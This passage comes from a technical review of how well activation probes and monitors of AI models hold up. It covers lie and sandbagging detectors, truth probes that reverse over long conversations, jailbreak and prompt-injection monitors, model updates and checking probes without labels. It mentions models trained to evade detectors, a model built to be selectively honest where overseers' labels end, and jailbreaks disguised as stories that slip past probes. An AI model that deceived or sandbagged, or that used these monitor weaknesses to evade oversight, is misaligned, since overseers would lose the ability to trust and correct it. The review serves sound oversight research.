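| Several writing styles (Kumar) | Collapsed | 0.979–0.983 | None from the new styles |
| Prompt pair that does best on average (Natarajan and colleagues) | 0.689 | 0.721 | 50 cases from each of three of the ten test datasets |
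| Best prompt pair for each dataset (Natarajan and colleagues) | 0.689 | 0.797 | All the test labels |
| Components that transfer best, insider trading (Yoo and Skapars) | 0.706 | 0.929 | Target labels |
| Components that transfer best, sandbagging (Yoo and Skapars) | 0.606 | 0.832 | Target labels |
| Components rated by a language model, insider trading (Yoo and Skapars) | 0.706 | 0.881 | None from the target |
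| Components rated by a language model, sandbagging (Yoo and Skapars) | 0.606 | 0.662 | None from the target |

Training on varied styles meets this condition, since a restyled lie keeps its original label. But it helps only against changes of style. Probes in the same study still failed to transfer between domains of deception, and a single direction reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. Training on a mix of different kinds of lie has helped less. When Cooney and colleagues retrained the instruction-pair probe on more varied instructions, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Hopkins and colleagues found that combining datasets didn't improve detection of new types of lie. Restyling separates a lie from its style, but adding a second kind of lie may just give the detector a second set of surface features to learn.

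Choosing the best prompt pair for each dataset requires labels that an overseer doesn't have, and picking the highest of many scores on the test data exaggerates the benefit. Natarajan and colleagues argue that an overseer who knows which kind of deception to expect could choose a matching pair in advance, and their tests on synthetic data give this some support. But an overseer can't choose a matching pair this way for kinds of lie that nobody has seen yet.

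When Yoo and Skapars used target labels to choose components, 8 to 15 of them were enough for a probe with weights fitted only on roleplay data to perform nearly as well as one fitted on the target data. This result is useful as a diagnosis because it shows that the roleplay data contained a direction that transfers, which ordinary fitting missed.

Finding that direction without target labels is the difficult part. Keeping the components with the most variance did poorly on both harder targets, and keeping those the original probe relied on most did no better than the original probe. Even keeping the components that best separate the target classes scored below chance on sandbagging. This may be because a component can separate lies from honest answers in both roleplay and sandbagging but in opposite directions, so the weight learned from roleplay has the wrong sign for sandbagging.

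Ratings by a language model recovered 78% of the possible improvement on insider trading and 25% on sandbagging. This is the most promising result here for an overseer without labels, but it covers only one model and one source dataset. It also relied indirectly on labels from other domains, because Yoo and Skapars used layer 15, which Ying and colleagues had found to transfer best between domains.

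*Rift* presents more favorable evidence for a shared signal. It describes each activation by its similarity to 48 reference examples, so that activations from different models can be compared. It reports that a probe built on Qwen detects lies by two other model families. The models were prompted to lie, so the result doesn't show that the signal extends to lies that models are trained to tell.

All these tests leave the model unchanged, but training a model against a detector can make the detector less reliable, because the model may learn to evade it instead of becoming honest. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* examines this risk.

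## Long conversations, live traffic and changed models

A tool can stop working when conversations grow long, when real users write differently from the people who made the test set, or when developers update their models. This can happen even if the questions get no harder and nobody tries to evade the tool.

### Answers that switch sides during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B. They made contrast pairs from yes/no questions, then fitted a logistic regression to the activations at the word "Yes" or "No" to separate factual answers from non-factual ones.

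A simple prompt reversed the first direction they found. After they told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with reversed answers, wrong answers to other questions scored as more factual than right ones. The direction may have tracked the answer the model was expected to give, which normally matches the truth. To separate the two, they added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data, still labelled by the truth, much as Jayabahu's labelled rival trials separated the secret bit from the prescribed answer.

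The new direction still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model discusses whether it is conscious. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. For each set of questions, Lampinen and colleagues calculated a margin, the sum over questions of

score of the right answer − score of the wrong answer

By the end of each conversation, the margin had become negative for questions about the conversation's topic but stayed positive for basic science questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. An overseer who tested the probe mid-conversation with basic science questions would therefore think it was working, even though it was ranking answers about the topic backwards.

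The model's own answers also changed, with accuracy falling from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. The probe failed on the questions where the model's answers had become least reliable.

The reversal occurred even when the model hadn't written the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues mostly replayed scripts from elsewhere, and a live conversation with Gemma about consciousness had a similar effect. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change, so the problem may be worse in more capable models.

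The effect of steering could also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction just before the answer, and adding it normally pushed the model towards "Yes". After the chakra conversation, adding it pushed the model towards "No". It still worked as intended after the consciousness conversation, so steering that works after one long conversation may fail after another.

### A failed direction or a different role

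Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing. In a dialogue where two AI systems argue about whether they are conscious, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. That is hard to explain as the model repeatedly gaining and losing knowledge. Stories clearly presented as science fiction had much less effect. When the researchers added an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers about chakras, the margin moved much of the way back but stayed negative.

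Even a one-line prompt can have an effect like this. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, told models to respond as an American liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. Without a persona, how "liberal" a word's representation was in Llama 3.1 8B did not correlate with how "good" it was (r = 0.02). Under the liberal persona the correlation was 0.75, and under the conservative persona "conservative" correlated with "good" about as strongly. Probes for truth and morality, fitted without a persona on uncontroversial statements, gave politically slanted ratings of controversial ones.

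But role-play doesn't always move a truth probe much. Sturgeon and colleagues had a model speak as a historical figure, and neither prompting nor finetuning did much to change how it represented the figure's false beliefs. Still, false claims the figure would have believed scored closer to "true" than false claims on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. The three studies used different models, topics and prompts, so we can't tell from them what determines the size of the effect.

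If the probe tracks the role's view, the model may still encode the truth along another direction. Lampinen and colleagues fitted their directions on generic questions, so their results do not show whether it does. One could label questions about the topic both outside and inside the conversation, fit a single probe to all of them, and test it on new conversations. If that probe worked, the original source cases had failed to separate truth from role. If only separate probes worked, the encoding had changed.

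### Short training prompts and very long inputs

A probe can also fail on a long input because the relevant text is only a small part of it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind fitted probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The short harmful prompts had fewer than 10,000 tokens. To make the long ones, the team placed a harmful request before, after or inside a large body of code. The comparable harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

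Suppose a prompt contains a harmful request of 500 tokens that each score 5, and 900,000 tokens of ordinary code that each score −1. The prompt's average score is −0.997, almost the same as for harmless code alone. Taking the highest score instead keeps the code from diluting the request's score, but it also gives a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens that many chances to produce a misleadingly high score.

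| How the probe combines token scores | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Average with learned weights (attention) | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Highest value of a running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% |
| Highest single-token scores (MultiMax) | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
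| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |

The ten-token window was a good compromise because it keeps one stray token from dominating the result and distant code from diluting it. It did nearly as well on long prompts as an attention probe trained on them, which cost 22 times as much to train.

Multi-turn attacks start with harmless or ambiguous questions and gradually become malicious. The training data included such conversations, but the ten-token probe missed about a quarter of the attacks. A short window may contain nothing suspicious if the intent becomes clear only across several turns. The running average caught far more of the attacks, but it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

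Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, also remained a problem. When Kramár and colleagues had a language model disguise attacks inside stories, the ten-token probe missed 42% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, missed 21%.

The team combined the two kinds of classifier in a cascade with two thresholds. The cascade passes prompts that the probe scores below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to the language model. A cascade with Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, and did best when it sent Flash about 8% of the prompts. The error bars were wide, so the ordering is uncertain. A cascade also misses any attack that the probe scores below the lower threshold, because the prompt never reaches the language model.

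### False alarms when bad cases are rare

Suppose a detector catches 97% of bad responses (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of good ones (its false-positive rate). If one response in a thousand is bad, a million responses include 1,000 bad ones, of which the detector catches 970. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 good ones, which is about ten false alarms for every bad response it catches.

| False-positive rate | Bad responses caught | False alarms | False alarms per true one | Share of alarms that are true |
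|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 970 | 9,990 | 10.3 | 8.9% |
| 2% | 970 | 19,980 | 20.6 | 4.6% |

If the false-positive rate doubles on new traffic, the number of false alarms per true alarm also doubles, though the AUROC might hardly change. A team able to review 11,000 alarms could read all of them before the change but only about half afterward. If it picks alarms at random, it will find about 510 of the 970 bad responses.

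A detector's false-positive rate can more than double on real users' prompts. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested jailbreak detectors on four language models. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of a curated collection of harmless instructions. On two collections of harmless prompts from real users, a linear probe flagged 12–20% of one and 15–26% of the other. The curated collection may have been unusually easy for the probe because some of the probe's harmless training examples came from the same source.

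Setting the threshold on real traffic brought the false-positive rate back to about 5%, but the probe then caught fewer attacks. Its average detection rate across 12 types of jailbreak fell from 77–95% to 40–71%, depending on the model. With a threshold meant to give 1% false positives, the average detection rate was only 19–42%, although the average AUROC was 0.88–0.95.

If attacks have similar scores, a small change in the threshold can greatly change how many are caught. Another detector in the same study had an AUROC of 0.942 for one type of jailbreak. It caught 11% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%.

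Changing a probe's threshold can't fix a poor ranking. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports that probes with AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad set of requests fell to 0.701 to 0.860 on 70 matched pairs of harmful and harmless ones. With the original thresholds, the probes let through between 1 and 22 of the 70 harmless requests. Considerable error remained even when the researchers used labelled pairs to choose new thresholds.

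Agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, give a detector many chances to raise a false alarm. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a 5% false-positive rate per check becomes 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, over ten independent checks. Gao also tested monitors on an agent that read tool results containing planted instructions. The agent tried each task ten times, and a false alarm was counted if the monitor flagged any safe attempt. Thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave 18.7% to 20.0%. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the threshold meant to give a 5% rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the planted instructions at least once.

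Reliably keeping the false-positive rate low also takes many harmless cases. Suppose an overseer sets its threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases. The chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds 5% is at most 0.95^m, which first drops below 5% at m = 59. For a 1% rate, the overseer needs 299 cases for the same confidence. The guarantee covers only new cases from the same distribution, so it no longer holds when the traffic changes.

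### Updating the model or replacing it

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted probes to two models, updated the models in various ways and tested how often the unchanged probes became unreliable. Quantization, which stores numbers at lower precision to save memory, lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in about 2% of cases, while finetuning did so in 43% to 54%. AUROC fell most for probes that detect private information and least for those that detect requests a model should refuse.

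New probes fitted to the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the information had mostly moved rather than disappeared. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. Ahmad and colleagues' correction for Arabic used the same idea. The repair succeeded in all 111 cases that needed it, but Duan set a modest standard for success, which was recovering half the lost AUROC or getting back above 0.70.

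Relative representations may allow a probe to move to an entirely different model. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe an activation by its angles to the activations of fixed anchor examples:

r(x) = [angle(h(x), h(a₁)), …, angle(h(x), h(a_k))]

Here h(x) is the activation for the new case, and a₁ to a_k are the activations for the anchors, which are the same inputs in every model. Suppose two anchors lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one model, and a new case lies at (1.73, 1). The new case makes angles of 30° and 60° with the anchors. A second model might use three coordinates, with the anchors at (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 5) and the new case at (0, 1.73, 1). The angles are the same, so a probe fitted to them gives the case the same score in both models.

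Real models won't match this neatly. Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers before measuring the angles, which avoids having to find corresponding layers. In one test, they read activations from the first 128 tokens of a model's solution to a MATH problem and predicted whether the final answer would be correct. They then applied the same probes to GSM8K:

| What changed after fitting | AUROC, ordinary probe | AUROC, anchored probe |
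|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.779 | 0.818 |
| The model | Not tested | 0.780 |
| The questions | 0.630 | 0.753 |
| The model and the questions | Not tested | 0.705 |

When both the model and the questions changed, the anchored probe still did better than an ordinary probe that was still used on its original model. But the change from MATH to GSM8K was from hard problems to easy ones, and an overseer needs a probe that transfers from easy problems to hard ones.

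Changing both also gave uneven results for detecting unsafe replies. A probe trained on curated prompts and tested on real conversations had an AUROC of 0.651, compared with 0.796 for a probe trained on real conversations and tested on curated prompts.

Other tests were more encouraging. An anchored probe fitted to a 1-billion-parameter Llama model predicted the correct answers to MMLU questions from a 70-billion-parameter model's activations with an AUROC of 0.948, nearly matching the 0.960 of a probe fitted to the larger model. Finetuning two Qwen models on refusals lowered the AUROC of ordinary probes by about 0.05 to 0.10, but lowered that of anchored probes by at most 0.042.

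However, the MATH probes were barely better than chance on GPT-OSS-20B, with an AUROC of 0.524. A probe fitted to that model's own labelled solutions reached 0.787, so the model's activations contained the information, but in a form the transferred probes couldn't use. Probes for the correct answers to trivia questions had transferred to the same model with an average AUROC of 0.944, so the failure on MATH couldn't have been predicted from that result.

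## Checking a tool where no answers exist

Bakker and Louizos had the answers to the mathematics problems, so they could tell that their probe had failed on GPT-OSS-20B. Without the answers, they would have had only the probe's scores. The fifth premise of the argument for reuse is that an overseer could notice such a failure without labels.

### What unlabelled cases can reveal

Domain adaptation is the study of classifiers trained on one kind of data and used on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for any classifier from a chosen family, such as all linear probes at one layer:

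target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The divergence d measures how much the source and target data differ. The term ½d is the largest difference, across all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often the two disagree on target cases and how often they disagree on source cases. λ is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the family can achieve. If the source error is 5%, ½d is 10% and λ is 2%, the target error is at most 17%.

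An overseer can measure the source error with the source labels. Estimating the divergence d takes only unlabelled cases, because the overseer can see whether two classifiers disagree without knowing the right answer. In practice, the overseer trains a classifier to tell source cases from target cases, and the better it does, the larger the divergence. But λ includes the best classifier's error on target cases, so nobody can calculate it without target labels.

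If no single direction works on both easy and hard cases, λ is large. If a good direction exists but the fit picked up a confound instead, λ can be small and the failure appears in d. In Jayabahu's game, a perfect probe for the secret bit and a perfect probe for the prescribed answer agree on every ally trial and disagree on every rival trial, so ½d is 1. Unlabelled rival trials would be enough to detect this disagreement, but not to determine which probe to trust.

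A small divergence doesn't make up for not knowing λ, as Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. In a version of their example, activations have one coordinate, so a linear probe can only cut the line at one point. The 100 source cases, all false, lie at the odd numbers from 1 to 199, and the 100 target cases, all true, lie at the even numbers from 2 to 200. A probe that classifies everything as false is right on every source case and wrong on every target case. Yet ½d is only 0.01, because any stretch of the line contains almost equal numbers of source and target cases, and λ accounts for the other 0.99 of the target error.

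The bound is more useful for explaining failures than for certifying a real probe. Its full version adds a term to allow for error in estimating d from a sample. For a linear probe on 4,096-dimensional activations, with 100,000 unlabelled cases of each kind, that term alone is about 4. This makes the bound uninformative, because an error rate can't exceed 1.

Other methods avoid the bound but still need assumptions. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) proves that estimating accuracy on unlabelled target cases is, in general, as hard as finding the best classifier for them. If a classifier is 90% accurate on source cases, the paper's own method finds the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed. If 70% of target cases exceed that level, the method estimates the target accuracy at 70%. The estimate would be far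 too high for a probe that is confident about questions with no answer, as several probes were in the tests by Canavan and colleagues.

### Agreement between probes

Suppose two probes are each wrong on 10% of cases and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one is wrong, which happens on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases. An overseer who sees this disagreement rate can solve 2p(1 − p) = 0.18 to recover the error rate, p = 0.1. The equation has a second solution, p = 0.9, so the overseer must also assume that the probes do better than chance. If both probes had reversed, they would agree on most cases and be wrong on nearly all of those.

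If the errors have correlation ρ, the share of cases on which both probes are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With two error rates of 10%, the correlation has a large effect on what the overseer would conclude:

| Errors | Both wrong | Disagree | Error rate inferred by assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 18% | 10% |
| Correlation of 0.28 | 3.5% | 13% | 7% |
| Identical | 10% | 0% | 0% |

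The middle row uses a correlation from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana's (2026) *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They fitted probes to 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters and counted how often two models' probes both labelled a false claim true. This happened for 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% when they used the models' own yes/no verdicts, adjusted to be "true" equally often. The probes did better because they were more accurate, not because their errors were more independent. Disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40% of the better probe's errors.

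Choosing models from different families helped little. It lowered the correlation between difference-in-means probes from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, that share was slightly higher when the models came from different families. Models also share errors in their written answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one collection of benchmarks, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

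Agreement can still be informative if it changes in step with accuracy. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, studied hundreds of neural networks, mostly image classifiers. For many pairs of source and target datasets, the networks' accuracies follow a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a·Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into the matching point on a bell curve. Baek and colleagues found that the rates at which pairs of networks agree follow nearly the same line as the networks' accuracies, so one can estimate the slope a and intercept b without target labels. If the agreement rates give a = 0.8 and b = −0.3, a network with 90% source accuracy should have about 77% target accuracy.

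These estimates were off by an average of at most two percentage points where agreement followed a line. On images of cancer tissue, neither agreement nor accuracy followed a line, so an overseer could have seen from the unlabelled images that the method was unreliable there. But the lines for agreement and accuracy matched only for neural networks, not for linear classifiers fitted to raw images.

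*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that linear probes on a pretrained model's activations can show the pattern. For an image model tested on corrupted pictures, the estimates were off by about 15% of the true accuracy when the probes started from different random weights, and by more than 35% when the probes differed only in the order or choice of training examples, because such probes agree too often on target cases. For probes on two small language models, the errors were between 5% and 12%, and no source of variety was consistently best. A fully trained logistic probe with a penalty on large weights ends up the same from any starting point, so an overseer using such probes would get no variety from random starts.

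*Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that classifiers relying on the same misleading feature agree more often, which leads agreement-based methods to overestimate their accuracy. Probes fitted on the same easy cases could all rely on familiar wording, and their agreement would then make them look more accurate than they are.

### Consistency under negation, paraphrase and translation

A probe that accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" must be wrong about one of them, and an overseer can see this without doing the arithmetic. This check would have caught the polarity failure described earlier, because that probe accepted both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France".

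Gorbett and colleagues use such pairs to set a lower bound on how often two probes make the same error. Suppose two probes both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those pairs they also both accept the true one. Accepting both claims is a contradiction, so these six pairs show that the shared error rate is at least 6%. In the other four pairs, both probes accept the false claim and at least one rejects the true one. If both reject it, their answers look the same as those of two correct probes to anyone who doesn't know which claim is true.

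On three of the datasets, checking for contradictions caught only 5% to 39% of the errors that probes shared. Gorbett and colleagues had trained these probes on both claims in each pair, which encourages consistent answers. Probes trained on one claim per pair contradicted themselves more, and the check then caught 20% to 98% of the shared errors. Consistency is therefore a weaker test of a probe that was trained to be consistent. Contrast-consistent search is an extreme case, because its training objective includes consistency.

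The check also requires exactly one true claim in each pair. "Larger" and "smaller" are both false if the numbers are equal, so carelessly generated pairs could make a good probe look inconsistent.

Paraphrasing or translating a statement should not change its truth score. A large change suggests that the probe responds to wording or language, unless the translation is wrong. But a probe for what most people believe would pass the paraphrase, translation and negation checks, because people who believe a false claim usually believe it in any wording and reject its negation.

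### Distance from the source cases

An overseer could distrust a probe on any case whose activation lies far from the source cases. This assumes that errors become more common with distance. Gorbett and colleagues tested whether a related score, the Mahalanobis distance from the centre of a pool of claims, could find false claims that two probes had both accepted. Its AUROC was 0.89 on simple factual statements but 0.50, which is chance level, on yes/no questions about passages. A distance check would also wrongly pass the odd and even numbers, because every target case lies next to a source case.

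Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) take a more direct approach in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on source cases and disagree with it as much as possible on target cases. If the critic disagrees on 3% of source cases and 40% of target cases, the discrepancy is 37 percentage points. If the first classifier's source error is 5%, its target error is then at most 42%, plus a correction for sample size. The bound assumes that the first classifier's error rate rises from source to target by no more than the discrepancy the critic found.

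An overseer can use the critic to look for confounds that nobody has thought of. In Jayabahu's game, it could find the secret bit when the overseer's probe had followed the prescribed answer. But a weak search can underestimate the discrepancy. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) points out that this makes the bound look tighter and can make it wrong. In the example with odd and even numbers, a perfect search over linear critics would still find a discrepancy of only one percentage point, although the probe is wrong on every target case.

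### Extrapolating along difficulty

If labels exist for several levels of difficulty, an overseer can fit a probe on the easiest level, measure its performance on each harder one and extend the trend to problems without labels. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that probes for correct answers transferred well between two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. On problems from AIME, a harder competition, the probes' confidence matched their accuracy less well. A gradual decline like this would give an overseer some warning that a probe was becoming less reliable.

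Extrapolation assumes that the pattern seen up to the last labelled level continues beyond it. That assumption failed for the single-fact probes that Poulis and colleagues fitted. An overseer with labels only up to pairs of facts would have predicted that the probes would work on counts over five cities, but they failed there.

A model could also cause such a break. The selectively honest model that Finke and colleagues built changes its behaviour where its overseer's labels run out, so even a perfect record up to that point would be weak evidence of what happens beyond it.

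### Labels that the overseer doesn't see

Experimenters can simulate a task without known answers by hiding the answers from the overseers. In a sandwiching experiment, the model is better at a task than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts supervise the model using the method being tested, and their results are then checked against the experts' judgements. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried this on two difficult question-answering tasks in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People who could question an unreliable model in conversation did better than both the model alone and people without its help.

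*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to people who want software built but can't check the code, and measures success by the gap between non-expert and expert supervision.

For a probe, a non-expert team would choose the source cases, layer, prompt and threshold before anyone revealed the expert labels. Many of the results in earlier sections don't meet this standard. For example, Ahmad and colleagues used target labels to choose layers, and Yoo and Skapars got their best results by using target labels to choose components. Sandwiching also covers only questions that some expert can answer.

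A small expert-labelled sample can help correct a probe's estimate of the share of answers that are right. Suppose the probe accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones in the sample, and accepts 45% of all target answers. If r is the share of target answers that are right, then 0.9r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.45, so r is about 36%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that this kind of correction still works if the sample has a different share of right answers, but the probe's error rates must be the same in the sample and the target cases. If the probe accepts 30% of wrong answers on the target cases instead of 20%, r is 25%.

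Leaving whole kinds of case out of training makes it possible to test whether a probe works on a new kind. A random test set can't show this, because it contains the same kinds of case as the training set. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that probes for language learners' proficiency did 37.9% worse on collections of writing left out of training, apparently because they had learned to detect language and topic.

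A new dataset doesn't always contain a new kind of case. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five deception probes had an AUROC of 1.000 on data like their training data. Four of the five scored above 0.95 on one new dataset, but none scored above 0.706 on a second. In the training data and the first new dataset, the honest and deceptive replies were identical and only the system prompt differed, while in the second the replies differed.

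The number of kinds of case tested matters more than the number of cases. If a probe works on ten kinds, each left out of training in turn, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate for new kinds is still 26%, no matter how many cases each kind contains. This limit also assumes that the next kind comes from the same pool as the first ten, which is probably not true of the hardest cases.

An overseer can record a frozen probe's scores now and check them when the answers become known. For example, a model might forecast the result of an experiment, or judge a conjecture that someone later settles with a machine-checked proof. Unlike the answers to published test questions, these answers can't have been in the model's training data.

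Labels that arrive late are an imperfect check. A forecast can turn out wrong even if the model reported its beliefs honestly, so the overseer needs enough forecasts to see whether about 70% of those scored at 0.7 come true. The questions that resolve soonest may also be the easier ones, and developers may have replaced the model by the time the answers arrive.

### Beating simpler methods

A probe can predict withheld labels well using only information visible in the text. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) decided before evaluating their probes what would count as using information in the activations. A probe's AUROC had to exceed that of the strongest baseline without access to the activations by at least 0.05, and the confidence interval for the difference had to exclude zero.

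They studied two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems. By restarting the model from many points in each failed attempt, they identified problems that were beyond it from the start and attempts that became unrecoverable partway through. They then tried to read these failures from the activations:

| Task | Model | Probe compared with best baseline | Met the standard |
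|---|---|---|---|
| Detect wrong final answers | 4B | AUROC 0.81 against 0.78 | No |
| Detect wrong final answers | 8B | AUROC 0.81 against 0.77 | No |
| Tell problems beyond the model from those it lost partway | 4B | AUROC higher by 0.049 | No |
| Tell problems beyond the model from those it lost partway | 8B | AUROC higher by 0.055 | Yes |
| Find the step where the attempt became unrecoverable | 4B | 46.3% within two steps against 46.9% | No |
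| Find the step where the attempt became unrecoverable | 8B | At most 42.9% within two steps against 50.3% | No |

The baseline for detecting wrong answers used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked. The probe beat this baseline by a statistically significant amount, so a study that did not require a 0.05 margin would have reported a success. The difference between 0.049 and 0.055 is too small to show that the larger model's activations are more informative.

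The baseline for finding the failing step was a guess at a fixed fraction of the way through the attempt. The 4B probe trained for this task did worse than the baseline in all ten runs, although an average of several probes did better in one of two versions. The labels may partly explain this, because they came from only 4 to 16 restarts at each point. The activations may therefore contain information about the failing step that these probes didn't find.

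Subhnil and colleagues also found that two probes on the same activations could rank failures in opposite orders. On the 8B model, one probe scored a randomly chosen unrecoverable attempt above a recoverable one 76% of the time, while a probe with a different training design did so 40% of the time. An overseer with only one of these probes might mistake its ranking for a fact about the model.

A stricter comparison uses queries with misleading wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trains probes to predict which capabilities a query requires. On ordinary queries, the probes were 94% accurate and the best text-only baseline was 86% accurate. On 220 queries with misleading wording, the probes were 60% accurate and the baseline was 39% accurate. The probes' larger lead on the misleading queries is good evidence that they used more than wording, but they still got four in ten of those queries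 wrong.

### Hint, filter or sole judge

People use a hint to decide which cases to examine first. This use is justified only if the tool ranks cases better than a simpler method does, on kinds of cases left out of the tool's training. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that two probes had both accepted and ranked them by how close they fell to either probe's decision boundary. Of the closest tenth, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all the accepted claims. People should also review some cases at random, or they may never discover the errors that the tool ranks low. A hint is of little use if nobody can judge the case even after a long investigation.

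A filter lets some cases through without further review, so its threshold must control errors on the target cases. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which uses labelled cases to set a confidence threshold that controls the error rate on new, similar cases. On average, the paper's probes were confident about 37% of test cases and made few errors on those. An overseer could let such cases through and send the rest to a person, but would need expert labels from current traffic to check the threshold, and new labels after each model update.

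Checking a sample of what a filter lets through isn't enough if bad cases are rare. If one response in a thousand is bad, a random sample of 299 responses has a 74% chance of containing no bad ones even if the filter catches nothing. The overseer also has to plant known bad cases, with kinds of fault that the filter's developers haven't seen, and count how many get through.

Using a tool as the sole judge means acting on its verdicts with no other check. This would require evidence that its error is low on the target cases, which means keeping λ small there, and only labels for those cases can show that. Expert labels withheld from the developers, deliberately planted faults and answers that become known later could together justify this use for a narrow task, if they covered many kinds of case and included models trained to conceal only what an overseer can't check. For questions that nobody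 will ever be able to answer, the evidence would have to come from understanding how the model computes the property and showing that it does so in the same way on easy and hard cases.
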